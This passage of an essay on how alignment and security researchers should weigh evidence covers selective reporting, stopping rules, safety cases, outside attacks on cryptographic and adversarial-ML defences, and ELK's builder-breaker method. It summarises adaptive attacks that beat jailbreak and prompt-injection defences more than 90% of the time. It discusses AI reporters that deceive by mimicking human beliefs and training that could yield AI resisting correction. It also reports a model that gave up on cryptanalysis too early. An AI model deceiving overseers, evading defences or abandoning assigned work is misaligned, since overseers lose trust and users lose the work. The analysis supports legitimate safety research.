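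More accurate judges were no more independent of one another. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time on one set of answers, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had found that accurate models share more errors, as do models from the same developer. In Hossain and colleagues' data, however, leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as three models from one company did, so a team may gain little by adding a judge from another company.

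Adding five weaker models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But a majority vote of just GPT, Claude and Grok was slightly more accurate (93.3%) than the mixed group's (91.5%). Agreement is more informative when judges are independent, but independence doesn't make up for poor judgement.

Additional agreement can even reduce confidence. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows this with a model of a police line-up. The model assumes that witnesses at a fair line-up pick out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time, while at an unfair line-up, where something draws attention to the suspect, they choose him 90% of the time whether or not he is guilty. Since fair line-ups produce plenty of disagreement, a long run of unanimous witnesses suggests an unfair one. If one line-up in 10,000 is unfair,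 ten unanimous witnesses are less convincing than three. If one in 100 is unfair, and guilt and innocence start out equally likely, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%.

This reversal cannot happen in the running example, because sound schemes pass every time. It could happen with a noisy test that good schemes often fail by accident, so a reviewer who sees a perfect score on such a test should examine the test itself.

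### When authors choose what to report

Suppose a team can run up to five independent adversarial checks on its scheme and report only a pass. A flawed scheme has a 30% chance of passing each check, so it has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of passing at least one. A sound scheme always passes. A reader who knows how the team reports its results should lower the chance of a flaw from 60% to only about 56%. A pass would lower it to 31% if the team ran a single check and reported the result either way.

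The authors can mislead readers without saying anything false. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines someone hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond, who must tell the truth but can leave things out. The seller points to a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds. A sensible buyer asks what this seller would have left out. In the running example, sound schemes never fail, so a single omitted failure would have shown that the scheme was unsound.

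Readers usually don't know how many checks the authors ran. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that they ran one check and would have reported any result, or that they tried up to five times to get a pass. The chance of a flaw after a reported pass is then 46%. This puts authors who ran one check and would have reported any result at a disadvantage, because the chance of a flaw after their pass is 31%. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) reaches a related result in a formal model where someone publicly commits to one experiment but can run more in private and choose which to disclose. If hiding results could benefit that person, and the audience is unsure enough how many more experiments they can run, they do worse than if they could bind themselves to running only the one.

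A reader could demand more passes. If the authors can make at most five attempts, a flawed scheme gets three passes only 16% of the time, and three reported passes lower the chance of a flaw to 20%. If they can make twenty attempts, a flawed scheme gets three passes 96% of the time, and the chance of a flaw is back at 59%. *Strategic Private Experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Schulte, 2014) shows that someone who hides bad results can still persuade by presenting enough good ones, if each test is accurate enough. But if they can present only a limited number of results and have too much at stake, they cannot persuade at all, presumably because the audience expects them to keep testing until they have enough good results to present.

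Making the number of attempts public is simpler. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how AI safety evaluations go wrong, recommends that researchers register their attacks and defences before running them and keep the null results. But researchers can still choose a favourable thing to test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous biological and chemical capabilities, warns about developers who report results only for models with safeguards in place. Those models may look less dangerous than they will be once users find a way around the safeguards.

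### When to stop checking

No finite number of checks brings the chance of a flaw to zero, so researchers need a rule for stopping. A simple one is to check again while

(chance of a flaw) × (chance that the check finds it) × (loss avoided by finding it)

is greater than the cost of the check. The table applies this to the running example after one confirming pass. It measures value as a share of the loss that finding the flaw would avoid.

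| Adversarial checks passed so far | Chance of a flaw | Value of one more adversarial check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 0.38 |
| 1 | 26% | 0.19 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.07 |

If each check takes resources worth 0.10 of the loss, the researchers should run two adversarial checks and then stop. Stopping straight after the confirming pass saves 0.10 but gives up a check worth 0.38, while running a third adversarial check uses 0.10 for a check worth 0.07. Motivated stopping would produce the first error and motivated continuation the second, though people can make either one honestly. It makes sense to run more checks when each takes fewer resources or the loss is worse. If each check takes resources worth only 0.01 of the loss, four adversarial checks are worth running.

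The rule assumes that the adversarial checks are independent. If they aren't, their value falls faster than the table shows. The rule also assumes that whoever finds a flaw will act on it, because finding a flaw doesn't by itself prevent any loss. The estimated downside of checking must include any harm from delay, which people dispute. If sound schemes sometimes fail the checks, it must also include the loss of the good schemes that researchers throw away.

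The rule also assumes that the developer will use the scheme unless a check finds something. But a developer who stops checking still has to decide whether the scheme is good enough to use. In the example, the odds of a flaw are still about 1 to 9 (a 10% chance) after the confirming pass and two adversarial passes. Kaur's rule for this decision is to deploy only if the odds that the model is unsafe are at most 1 to *L*, where deploying an unsafe model is *L* times as bad as delaying a safe one. Odds of 1 to 9 are low enough if *L* is 5, but not if it is 100. A developer who puts *L* at 100 should keep the scheme out of use. For that developer, another check is valuable because it might clear the scheme, and they should calculate its value on that basis.

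### If the numbers are guesses

The 60% chance of a serious flaw is an assumption, which an author who wants to stop can lower and a critic who wants more checks can raise. The calculation shows how much each would have to change it. With the other inputs unchanged, skipping the adversarial checks makes sense only for someone who, before any check, put the chance of a serious flaw below about 17%, and demanding a third check makes sense only for someone who put it above about 70%. For an untried scheme in a young field, 17% would be a bold claim. A figure above 70% is easier to defend, so the case against a third check is weaker than the case against stopping at once.

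Uncertainty about the detection rate makes repeated passes less informative, much as a shared blind spot does. Suppose the adversarial check finds either 95% or 45% of flaws, and the researcher thinks the two equally likely. The average is still 70%, so the first pass is as strong evidence as before. But that pass also makes it more likely that the check is the poor one, so a second pass is weaker evidence. If the scheme starts with a 60% chance of a flaw, two passes leave a 19% chance, compared with 12% if the rate were certainly 70%.

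People with a stake in the outcome often supply all these inputs. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, describe writing a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, as an example of motivated reasoning. They want people outside the company to look for flaws, on the theory that the critics' bias will offset the developers'. The biases may not cancel out, since one may be stronger than the other. They decide which doubts to investigate first using nearly the same criteria as the stopping rule: how likely the doubt is to hold up, how much it would damage the argument, and how much work it would take to resolve.

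### The chance that the argument is wrong

Some claims of safety come from calculation, with no test at all. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a million, it gives the risk on the condition that its argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

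Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that its argument is faulty and a 10% risk of catastrophe if it is. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes just under one in a million to the total risk. The possibility that it is faulty contributes 0.10 × 0.01, or one in a thousand. The total risk is therefore about one in a thousand, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is faulty. Cutting the claimed risk to one in a billion would make almost no difference to the total.

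To indicate how often careful arguments are faulty, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They treat this as a lower bound, since many flawed papers never get retracted. They also distinguish three ways an argument can fail. The background theory may be inadequate, the model may leave out something important, or someone may make a mistake in the calculation, which is the only one of the three that rechecking the arithmetic can catch.

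They apply this to fears that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. One analysis put the risk from a collider at Brookhaven, in the United States, below two in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had even a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times that bound. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the reasoning, though their corrected estimate was lower still.

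One objection, that an unknown error could just as easily mean the true risk is lower, is right for a claimed risk of 40% but not for one in a billion, which has almost no room to fall. Another is that the reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. They accept that their own argument might be wrong too. But if their method would raise a claimed risk of one in a billion to one in a million, even someone who is 90% sure that their argument is wrong should raise it to about one in ten million.

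The weakest part of the calculation is P(X | not A), the risk if the argument fails, because there is seldom a good way to estimate it. If it is 0.1% instead of 10%, the risk in the example falls from one in a thousand to about one in 90,000, which is still eleven times the claimed figure but might lead to a different decision. Alignment researchers have less reason than physicists to assume that this probability is tiny, because they design their schemes to prevent a danger they already take seriously.

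Barrett and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with a small piece of a safety case about AI-assisted cyberattacks. It had seven parts, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each part, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. They doubted that anyone could be that confident in claims about future events. They also noticed that an author who spells out more assumptions gets a lower score, even though the longer argument may be more careful. The overall score is therefore a poor way to compare a thorough safety case with a vague one.

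### Does a second argument help?

It helps if the second argument can survive the failure of the first. Ord and colleagues praise a safety study of the Large Hadron Collider for building its case in layers. It argued that any tiny black holes would quickly decay. If they didn't decay, they could not lose their electric charge, and charged black holes from cosmic rays would already have proved harmless. If that was wrong too, the long lives of certain dense stars would rule out black holes that grow fast enough to threaten the Earth.

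Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, studied how much a second argument adds to confidence in a safety claim. They modelled software that must fail fewer than once in every 1,000 times it is needed. The first argument is that the software has passed thousands of tests. This depends on the oracle, the procedure that decides whether each output was correct. The second is a mathematical proof that the software meets its specification, which depends on the specification being right. Someone who misunderstood what the software should do could easily get both the oracle and the specification wrong.

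In a favourable example, where a mistake in one argument made a mistake in the other less likely, each argument alone left 12% doubt and the two together left 4.5%. Multiplying the doubts would have given 1.4%, which is far too optimistic. In another example, where mistakes in the testing and the proof tended to occur together, testing alone left 7.4% doubt and adding the proof lowered it only to 6.2%. In a third, nearly 20,000 successful tests added less than 0.01 percentage points to the confidence a proof had already given.

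A passed check could even lower confidence. In one case from Littlewood and Wright, testing alone gave 99.96% confidence, and adding a successful proof reduced it to 96.7%. Flawless software was very rare in this example, while a wrong specification would let any software pass. A proof that the software was flawless therefore suggested that the specification might be wrong, and doubt about the specification rose from 0.04% to 3.7%. Littlewood and Wright concede that some of the numbers behind this case look unrealistic, and they take no position on whether real experts would ever hold such beliefs. The smaller gains from related assumptions don't depend on such numbers.

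The researcher with the approval-trained model has two arguments of this kind. The first is that raters dislike harmful answers, and the second is that her raters have seen the model's answers and found nothing wrong. Both arguments fail if raters cannot recognise some kinds of harm. She would learn more by planting harmful answers that look harmless and counting how many the raters catch.

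## What happens to designs that only their authors have checked?

Other people often break designs that only their authors have checked, and often soon. The evidence comes from cryptography, the study of attacks on machine-learning models, and safety engineering. Cryptography provides the best evidence because anyone can count the failures in a long, fixed list of designs.

### An intern's assignment

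Wei Dai, who worked in cryptography and now writes about AI risk, tells a typical story in *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics*. As an intern at a large software company, Dai had to try to break a pseudorandom number generator, a program whose output should be unpredictable to anyone who doesn't know its secret starting value. An employee in another department had invented it and planned to use it in a product, rejecting the standard advice to pick an established algorithm that had already survived many attempts to break it.

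Dai had no experience with this kind of cryptography, and none of the department's three full-time cryptographers specialised in attacking it. Even so, Dai quickly found a way to predict the generator's output. A general warning that amateur designs are usually insecure had not moved the inventor, but this attack persuaded them to give up and use an established algorithm.

According to Dai, such experiences are so common that everyone in cryptography soon learns how easy it is to be overconfident. The lesson has become a slogan, "don't roll your own crypto", which means that people can invent new ciphers but shouldn't deploy one until others have reviewed it extensively and agree that it is probably secure.

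### Sixty-nine designs

One intern's success could be a fluke, but a public competition can show how often designs are broken. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked cryptographers for encryption and signature schemes that would resist quantum computers, and in 2017 it posted 69 complete submissions. *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (Bernstein, 2023) followed all 69. Bernstein helped break several of them and has sharply criticized how NIST chose among the rest, but his counting rule is lenient to the designs. He counts a design as broken only if published work clearly makes its smallest version easier to crack than AES-128, a standard cipher with a 128-bit key, and he counts unclear cases as unbroken.

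By the time NIST chose its second-round candidates in January 2019, other cryptographers had broken 21 of the 69 submissions. For 14 of those, they had demonstrated the attack as well as estimating the computation it required. One attack recovered the secret in less than a minute, and another forged signatures in under a second. By November 2023, the number of broken submissions had reached 33.

| Group | Designs | Broken by November 2023 |
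|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 69 | 33 (48%) |
| Unbroken at the end of round 1 | 48 | 12 (25%) |
| Unbroken, and chosen by NIST for round 2 | 28 | 10 (36%) |
| Unbroken, but passed over by NIST | 20 | 2 (10%) |

At most 52% of the submissions were secure. Bernstein writes that an optimist might have expected at least 90%, since the designers would already have looked for dangers and removed them. He also cites an estimate, based on the 15 entries to the earlier competition that produced AES, that a new design had about a one in three chance of a public break within a year.

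These figures can replace two invented ones in the earlier arithmetic, the 60% chance of a flaw and the 70% detection rate. At least 48% of the designs were flawed when their authors submitted them. The first round of public attack found 21 of the 33 designs now known to be flawed, or 64%, and a design that survived it still had a 25% chance of being broken later. The true figures are probably worse, because any further breaks will raise the 48% and the 25% and lower the 64%.

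Some flaws took years to find. NIST advanced a scheme called SIKE to its fourth round a few weeks before two teams independently published fast attacks on it. One attack broke a version of SIKE in about ten minutes on a single processor core.

In the bottom half of the table, the designs NIST picked surprisingly did worse than the ones it passed over. If NIST had chosen at random and each design had failed independently, the chance of a result this lopsided would have been less than one in 100. But as Bernstein points out, the failures weren't independent, so the gap is less striking than it looks. One paper broke four of the ten failed designs, all four of which relied on the same kind of mathematics, and another broke two more. By his list, the ten failures came from about six separate lines of attack.

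Bernstein suggests that NIST may have favoured fast schemes, and that faster schemes may be weaker. He also considers a more innocent explanation, that people tried harder to break the designs NIST had chosen. If so, some of the 18 unbroken designs that NIST passed over may have survived partly because they received less scrutiny. The fact that a design is unbroken means little without knowing how many people tried to break it.

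### HAWK

Outside review can also miss weaknesses for a long time. HAWK, a digital signature scheme, entered a later NIST competition and survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Then Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model working with one researcher, found a much better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the attack halves the effective key size. For the smallest version, the expected work of recovering a key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, about 67 million times fewer. Larger keys remain impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long for the same security, which would remove much of its appeal.

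The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in the branch of mathematics that HAWK uses. Earlier work had proved that a certain kind of symmetry would permit an attack if anyone could find it efficiently, but had left open whether anyone could. The case for HAWK's security therefore included a claim that specialists knew was unsettled.

The Hacker News (2026) reports that HAWK's designers helped verify the result and then withdrew the scheme. In *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, a post on the website of the security company Entrust, Wetmore (2026) calls this encouraging because the evaluation process worked. The outcome is encouraging, since nobody had deployed HAWK, but it is less reassuring that two years of review had missed the flaw. If the competition had ended a little sooner, HAWK might have become a standard with the flaw still in it.

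Anthropic's account also describes two cases of giving up too early. In the HAWK project, two copies of the model investigated the idea that eventually worked. The first rejected it as infeasible, and the second found a way to use it. In a separate project on AES, the model ended its early runs by writing that such a heavily studied cipher had nothing easy left to find. After the researcher told it several times to look for something new, it found a way to speed up the best known attacks of one type by 200 to 800 times, though only on a version of AES weakened to seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. The model had given up because of the cipher's reputation. This wasn't motivated stopping, since "no attack" was the unwelcome answer. Human reviewers may be just as quick to stop looking for flaws in a design that many others have already examined.

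Attempts like these are becoming much easier to make. CryptanalysisBench is a set of 191 code-breaking tasks released in July 2026. According to The Hacker News, five AI models each broke 65% to 86% of the schemes in its easier tier and six to 12 of the full-strength ones. An author who submits a new cipher today can expect harder testing than the 2017 entrants faced, and could also do much of that testing before submitting.

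### Defences that passed their own tests

Researchers who defend image classifiers have had less success than cryptographers, although their designs should be easier to check. About a decade ago, a paper on neural networks showed that changes to a picture too small for people to see can make a model misclassify it. In one example, a model that had recognised a tabby cat classified the altered picture as guacamole with 99% confidence. Thousands of papers on the problem followed, and many proposed defences.

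Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher who has broken many of these defences, described the results to an audience of alignment researchers in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. Researchers can use the mathematics that trains a model to search for pictures that fool it, so properly testing a defence is nearly automatic, whereas people have to hunt for bugs in ordinary software one at a time. Even so, many defences that passed their authors' tests failed Carlini's.

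Carlini demonstrated this on a defence published that year at a leading security conference. The model classified 92% of ordinary test images correctly. When Carlini ran the authors' own attack on a sample of images, accuracy rose to about 100%. An attack that raises accuracy is faulty, but the authors had offered an explanation for the rise in their paper. Carlini changed one character of the attack code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

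The authors saw the warning sign and explained it away. They may not have wanted to deceive anyone, including themselves. They could have asked whether they would have accepted such a strange result if it had counted against the defence.

Three reviews found the same problem across many defences. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences accepted at one major conference. Seven of them worked mainly by disrupting the signal that standard attacks follow. Pictures that fooled the model still existed, but standard attacks could no longer find them. The three researchers designed attacks for each of the seven defences and broke six completely and one partly. The defences had passed their original tests because those tests used attacks that the defences happened to disable.

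To fix this, many authors began testing their defences with *adaptive* attacks, which take account of how the defence works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Florian Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke all 13 of the newer defences they examined, even though the authors had tried to test them adaptively. Those authors knew which kind of test to run but ran weak versions of it. Someone who has spent months building a defence is likely to attack it in the ways it was built to resist.

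The same has happened with defences for language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, tested 12 defences meant to stop prompts that make a model break its rules or obey instructions hidden in a document. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

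Carlini gave the talk and took part in all three reviews, so much of this evidence comes from one person and his collaborators. This matters less than it would for a survey or an opinion, because a successful attack produces an input that anyone can feed to the model to check the result.

### The aircraft that was "safe anyway"

Engineers can't repeatedly crash an aircraft to see what goes wrong, so in several industries they rely on safety cases. The quality of a safety case may be limited by its authors' willingness to find that the system isn't safe.

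On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the aircraft with no automatic fire suppression. Faulty design had created that danger decades earlier.

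The aircraft's manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished a safety case for it the year before. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards marked "open" and 30% "unclassified", according to a summary of the review in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) told a conference of nuclear engineers that the hazard that destroyed the aircraft was among those nobody had dealt with properly.

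Thirty years of flying is some evidence that a design is safe, but only weak evidence that it has no rare fault. The evidence was also out of date, because the aircraft were ageing and the air force had been using them more heavily since the late 1990s. The record was less clean than it seemed, because there had been fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s. Haddon-Cave says that the leaks alarmed no one and that people came to treat them as normal.

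The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* reports that the review criticised a man who should have provided independent assurance but had signed off BAE Systems' reports, or approved others signing them off, without reading them. An outside signature adds no assurance if the signer hasn't read the work. The engineers and crews at the Nimrod's home base were the people most likely to notice a leaking joint, but they had no part in writing the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed.

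Haddon-Cave complained that military safety cases in general had become self-fulfilling prophecies. The people who wrote them argued that a system was safe when they should have examined how it might be unsafe. Auditors checked whether the writers had followed the procedure, but seldom whether the argument was any good. He found similar criticisms in an earlier inquiry into a rail crash.

### Does arguing for safety create the bias?

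Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thinks the trouble lies in the task of proving a system safe. In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she says that it is always possible to argue that something is safe and to produce evidence for it, whether it is safe or not. People who set out to prove a system safe will focus on evidence that it is. She proposes that certifiers stop basing their decisions on arguments for safety.

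She cites the Nimrod accident as support but overstates what the inquiry found. She says in her slides that the inquiry placed primary responsibility for the accident on the use of safety cases. In his summary, Haddon-Cave lists the failed safety case as one of seven factors, which also include bad design, ageing and budget cuts. He calls it the best opportunity to catch the fatal risk, but he also calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly, and he recommended keeping them. He wanted to rename them "risk cases", shorten them, and have the armed services write them with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the equipment.

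The new name reflects, on a small scale, the change of question that security mindset calls for, but Haddon-Cave does not test whether it changes what authors do.

Leveson prefers a method that starts from the losses people want to prevent and works backwards to the ways a system could cause them. She reports that analysts with no stake in the project applied it to a new US missile defence system. They found so many ways the system could launch a missile by accident that testing and deployment stopped for six months. In many of these scenarios every component worked as intended, so a search for broken parts would have missed them. This is good evidence that a deliberate search for failures finds more of them, though it is Leveson's account of her own method and doesn't say how many of the scenarios were realistic.

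The safety specialists Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call her worry about confirmation bias credible. They reject some other criticisms as resting on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development.

Leveson had suggested that safety cases draw regulators into the mindset of the people who wrote them. In the System Safety Mailing List's *NYTimes* (2014) thread, Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld asked why, if confirmation bias is such a big problem, "DERs" in civil aviation don't suffer from it badly. DERs are engineers whom the US aviation regulator authorises to approve designs on its behalf, and many of them work for the manufacturers. Perhaps they avoid the problem because they check designs against detailed technical rules, many of which exist because something once went wrong. A hopeful author has less room to go astray when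 somebody else sets the questions, but alignment researchers have no such rules to check their proposals against.

### The stories nobody tells

All this evidence is skewed toward failures, because they are more likely to be reported. An intern who spent a month trying and failing to break a colleague's generator would have little to write about, and governments rarely hold inquiries into aircraft that haven't crashed. A collection of famous breaks therefore makes failure look more common than it is.

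This affects the NIST record least, because Bernstein counted every submission, including the 36 that nobody is known to have broken. But the 48% failure rate depends on his demanding threshold, and some of the designs he counts as broken would be very hard to crack in practice. Attackers had demonstrated their attacks on 20 of the 69 (29%). The entrants were also unusual. They were proposing new schemes for a difficult purpose, which would make failure more likely than for a routine design, but they knew that strangers would attack their work in public, so they had more reason than most authors to check it first.

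Athalye and his colleagues also worked from a fixed pool, the defences of one type from a single conference. In the two later reviews, the researchers chose which defences to attack, and might have chosen ones that looked weak. Carlini answered this complaint in his talk by looking at the best defences instead of the worst. Their accuracy under attack on a standard set of images had risen steadily until 2020, and at that rate would have reached about 90% by the time he spoke. Instead, progress had stalled for four years, and choosing weak defences can't explain a stall among the best ones.

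Nobody has counted how many aircraft with safety cases as poor as the Nimrod's flew until retirement without a fire, or how many accidents good safety cases prevented. The Nimrod therefore shows how an assumption of safety can shape an analysis, but not how often this happens. Leveson says there is almost no evidence that safety cases work, but one disaster is not much evidence that they cause harm.

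### When no attack can settle it

Cryptographers and people who attack image classifiers can demonstrate a failure that a design's author has to accept, which alignment researchers often can't do. Dai calls this a "clean attack". If someone can predict a random number generator's next output, it doesn't matter how confident its inventor was or how much influence they had in the company.

Some alignment schemes depend on philosophical claims, for instance about what human values are and whether people can be mistaken about their own. Dai says critics of such claims can usually only show that an idea has an implication that seems wrong or conflicts with other popular ideas. The idea's supporters can then accept the implication. For example, a critic might show that a theory of value would approve of deceiving people for their own good and conclude that the theory is false, while a committed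 supporter concludes that such deception is sometimes fine. No experiment can settle that disagreement.

Dai has often tried to persuade people in this way and almost always failed. That could mean they were stubborn, or that the objections were weaker than Dai thought. In cryptography, an onlooker could find out which by running the attack.

The intern's colleague also had a replacement for his failed generator, an algorithm that had survived years of attack. One reader commented under Dai's post that no theory about the nature of morality has a comparable record. An alignment researcher who gives up a doubtful philosophical assumption will probably have to replace it with another doubtful one. Dai replied that the comparison was meant only to show that people in both fields are very prone to overconfidence, and that cryptographers have simply had it pointed out to them more often.

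Dai advises designing schemes that don't depend on controversial philosophical ideas. Where that isn't possible, the author should explain why the outcome would be acceptable under each position that people currently find plausible. This resembles hashing the password file, because the scheme's safety no longer depends on one contested claim being true.

For image classifiers, the goal is easy to state, since the model should give the altered picture its original label. Carlini asks alignment researchers how they would write a rule such as "never explain how to build a bomb" as a mathematical function that is 1 whenever the model breaks the rule and 0 otherwise. He doesn't know how to do it. An automatic search would also need a score that shows when an attack is getting closer to success. People use rough substitutes and sometimes find failures this way, but a search that finds none doesn't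 show that there are none.

A questioner suggested that text might be easier to defend than images, since a sentence can vary in far fewer ways than a picture. Carlini agreed that this could make a large difference, but thought it would still be much harder to tell whether a defence for text worked. He said he could judge a new defence for image classifiers in two days, but that he didn't think anyone knew how to do the same for a language model.

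The 2025 review shows that attackers can still show that a defence fails without a perfect definition of a harmful answer, because they can recognise a blatant one. They can't, however, show that the defence holds. The same applies to the researcher with the approval-trained model. If a critic gets her model to give bomb-making instructions that her raters approve of, she has to accept that as a failure. If the critic instead shows her an answer that flatters a user into a bad decision, she can reply that the user liked it and that respecting people's preferences was the point. They then disagree about what she should have been aiming for, and a better attack won't resolve that.

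Even cryptographers sometimes have to argue about whether an attack works. The attack on HAWK can be run in full on a computer, so it was fairly easy to check. The attack on weakened AES would take far too much computing to run. The model found it in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Most objections to alignment proposals are even harder to check, because they concern AI systems that don't exist yet.

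## How can a researcher attack an alignment proposal on paper?

Even if the AI system in an alignment proposal doesn't exist yet, a researcher can attack the argument that it would be safe. She can rewrite the argument using only plain factual claims and ask whether she believes each one. Or she can propose a scheme and have a colleague describe a specific situation in which it would fail. Both methods require little besides time, so she can use them before anyone has spent years on a bad idea.

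### Turning hopes into facts

Yudkowsky describes the rewriting method at the end of the dialogue on security mindset that MIRI published. A designer writes down the safety story, checks that it includes every factual assumption, and asks whether she really believes each of them. The difficulty is in the wording. The philanthropist in the dialogue begins with "The login system works to keep out attackers", which only restates what she wants. The security professional calls such language "goal-laden", and asks her to explain why an attacker would fail. Her answers improve slowly:

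- "The password is too hard to guess." What counts as "too hard" depends on what the owner wants.
- The password has high enough entropy that the attacker can't try enough guesses. "Enough" has the same fault, and replacing it with "sufficient" doesn't help.
- Every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, and no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses. The security professional has to supply this version.

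The professional breaks even "can make" into three claims: the system rejects guesses less than a second apart, the attacker gives up within a month, and the attacker opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once. A month has about 2.6 million seconds, so these limits allow about 780 billion guesses. Fifty bits of entropy means about 1.1 quadrillion equally likely passwords, so the attacker has roughly a 1 in 1,400 chance of guessing a particular one.

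Now that the claim has numbers instead of "too hard to guess," a critic can see how to attack each one. They can test whether the server enforces the one-second gap, ask how many connections a criminal could rent, or point out that the gap doesn't slow a thief who has the password file.

A researcher could keep asking "why do you believe that?" forever, so Yudkowsky stops at statements of neutral fact that don't mention anyone succeeding or failing. He adds that "yes, I do believe that" is sometimes the right answer, and that the exercise isn't a display of modesty.

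Yudkowsky's AI version begins with "I believe my AGI won't want to kill anyone", where AGI means an AI with general, human-like abilities. He replaces this belief with assumptions about gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a neural network to reduce its errors. He grants that some settings of those numbers would produce a network that works out how to kill its programmers. But he supposes that training on some measure of error, L, will reach only settings in a region Q with properties P, and that no setting with those properties would produce such a network.

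Yudkowsky calls this unfinished because it still has "too much goal-laden language". It names the outcome he fears, and he has not specified L, P and Q. But it splits one hope into a claim about where training ends up and a claim about what kind of network is there, and a critic can attack either claim.

The researcher with the approval-trained model could go further, because her claims are narrower. She might replace "raters will notice harmful answers" with "raters spend one minute on each answer and don't run any code in it". The second claim is easy to check and suggests a way for harmful answers to get through.

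Yudkowsky introduces the procedure as advice that is "probably not going to work", and thinks it would mainly help people who are already good at imagining attacks. It also doesn't help a researcher find an assumption that never occurs to her, so she may need someone else to find it.

### The builder and the breaker

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, divide the work between a builder and a breaker. The report comes from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded. It asks how to train an AI system to tell people what it has worked out about the world, and calls the part of the system that answers questions the reporter. Each round has five steps:

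1. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter.
2. The breaker describes a test case, a specific way the world or the AI could be, in which the training might fail.
3. The builder describes the honest reporter that the training should produce in that case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the training could produce instead.
5. The builder may argue that the breaker's case is impossible or inconsistent, and can demand more details.

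If the builder wins the argument, the breaker looks for another case. If the breaker wins, the builder needs a new proposal.

The breaker wins only if the reporter gives a clearly wrong answer to a concrete question that it understands, and the AI has the information to answer correctly. These conditions avoid some of the disputes that Dai described, which no attack could settle.

Christiano had described the same approach earlier that year in *My research methodology* (2021), where one person alternates between the two roles. He rejects a training method if there is any plausible story in which it produces an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. He also rejects a method if it costs so much more than unsafe training that it can't compete.

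The breaker's story also has to survive scrutiny. In one of Christiano's examples, the proposal is to search only for models of the world that a person could understand. In the failure story, an AI predicts everything by simulating atoms, so it never needs concepts such as "person". Christiano then noticed that this was impossible, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. But the AI could use a rougher model that was still unfamiliar to people, which would cause the same problem.

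### A diamond in a vault

Christiano and colleagues work through an imaginary example in which an AI controls the machinery of a vault that protects a diamond. Its predictor forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and people choose a sequence whose forecast looks good. But some sequences would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and their forecasts would still look good. The predictor must have taken the tampering into account to forecast the video correctly, so the builder wants a reporter that will reveal it.

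The builder first suggests training the reporter on easy cases, using labels from people who fully understand the situation. The builder hopes that a reporter that answers these honestly will also answer the hard ones honestly.

The breaker replies that two different reporters would do equally well on those labels. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's information into human terms. The *human simulator* reports what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the tampering is invisible to people, which is when the answer matters. If the labels contain human mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it copies them. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* gives a comic example in which someone asks such a model for a superintelligent insight and it answers that "your outgroup" causes all problems.

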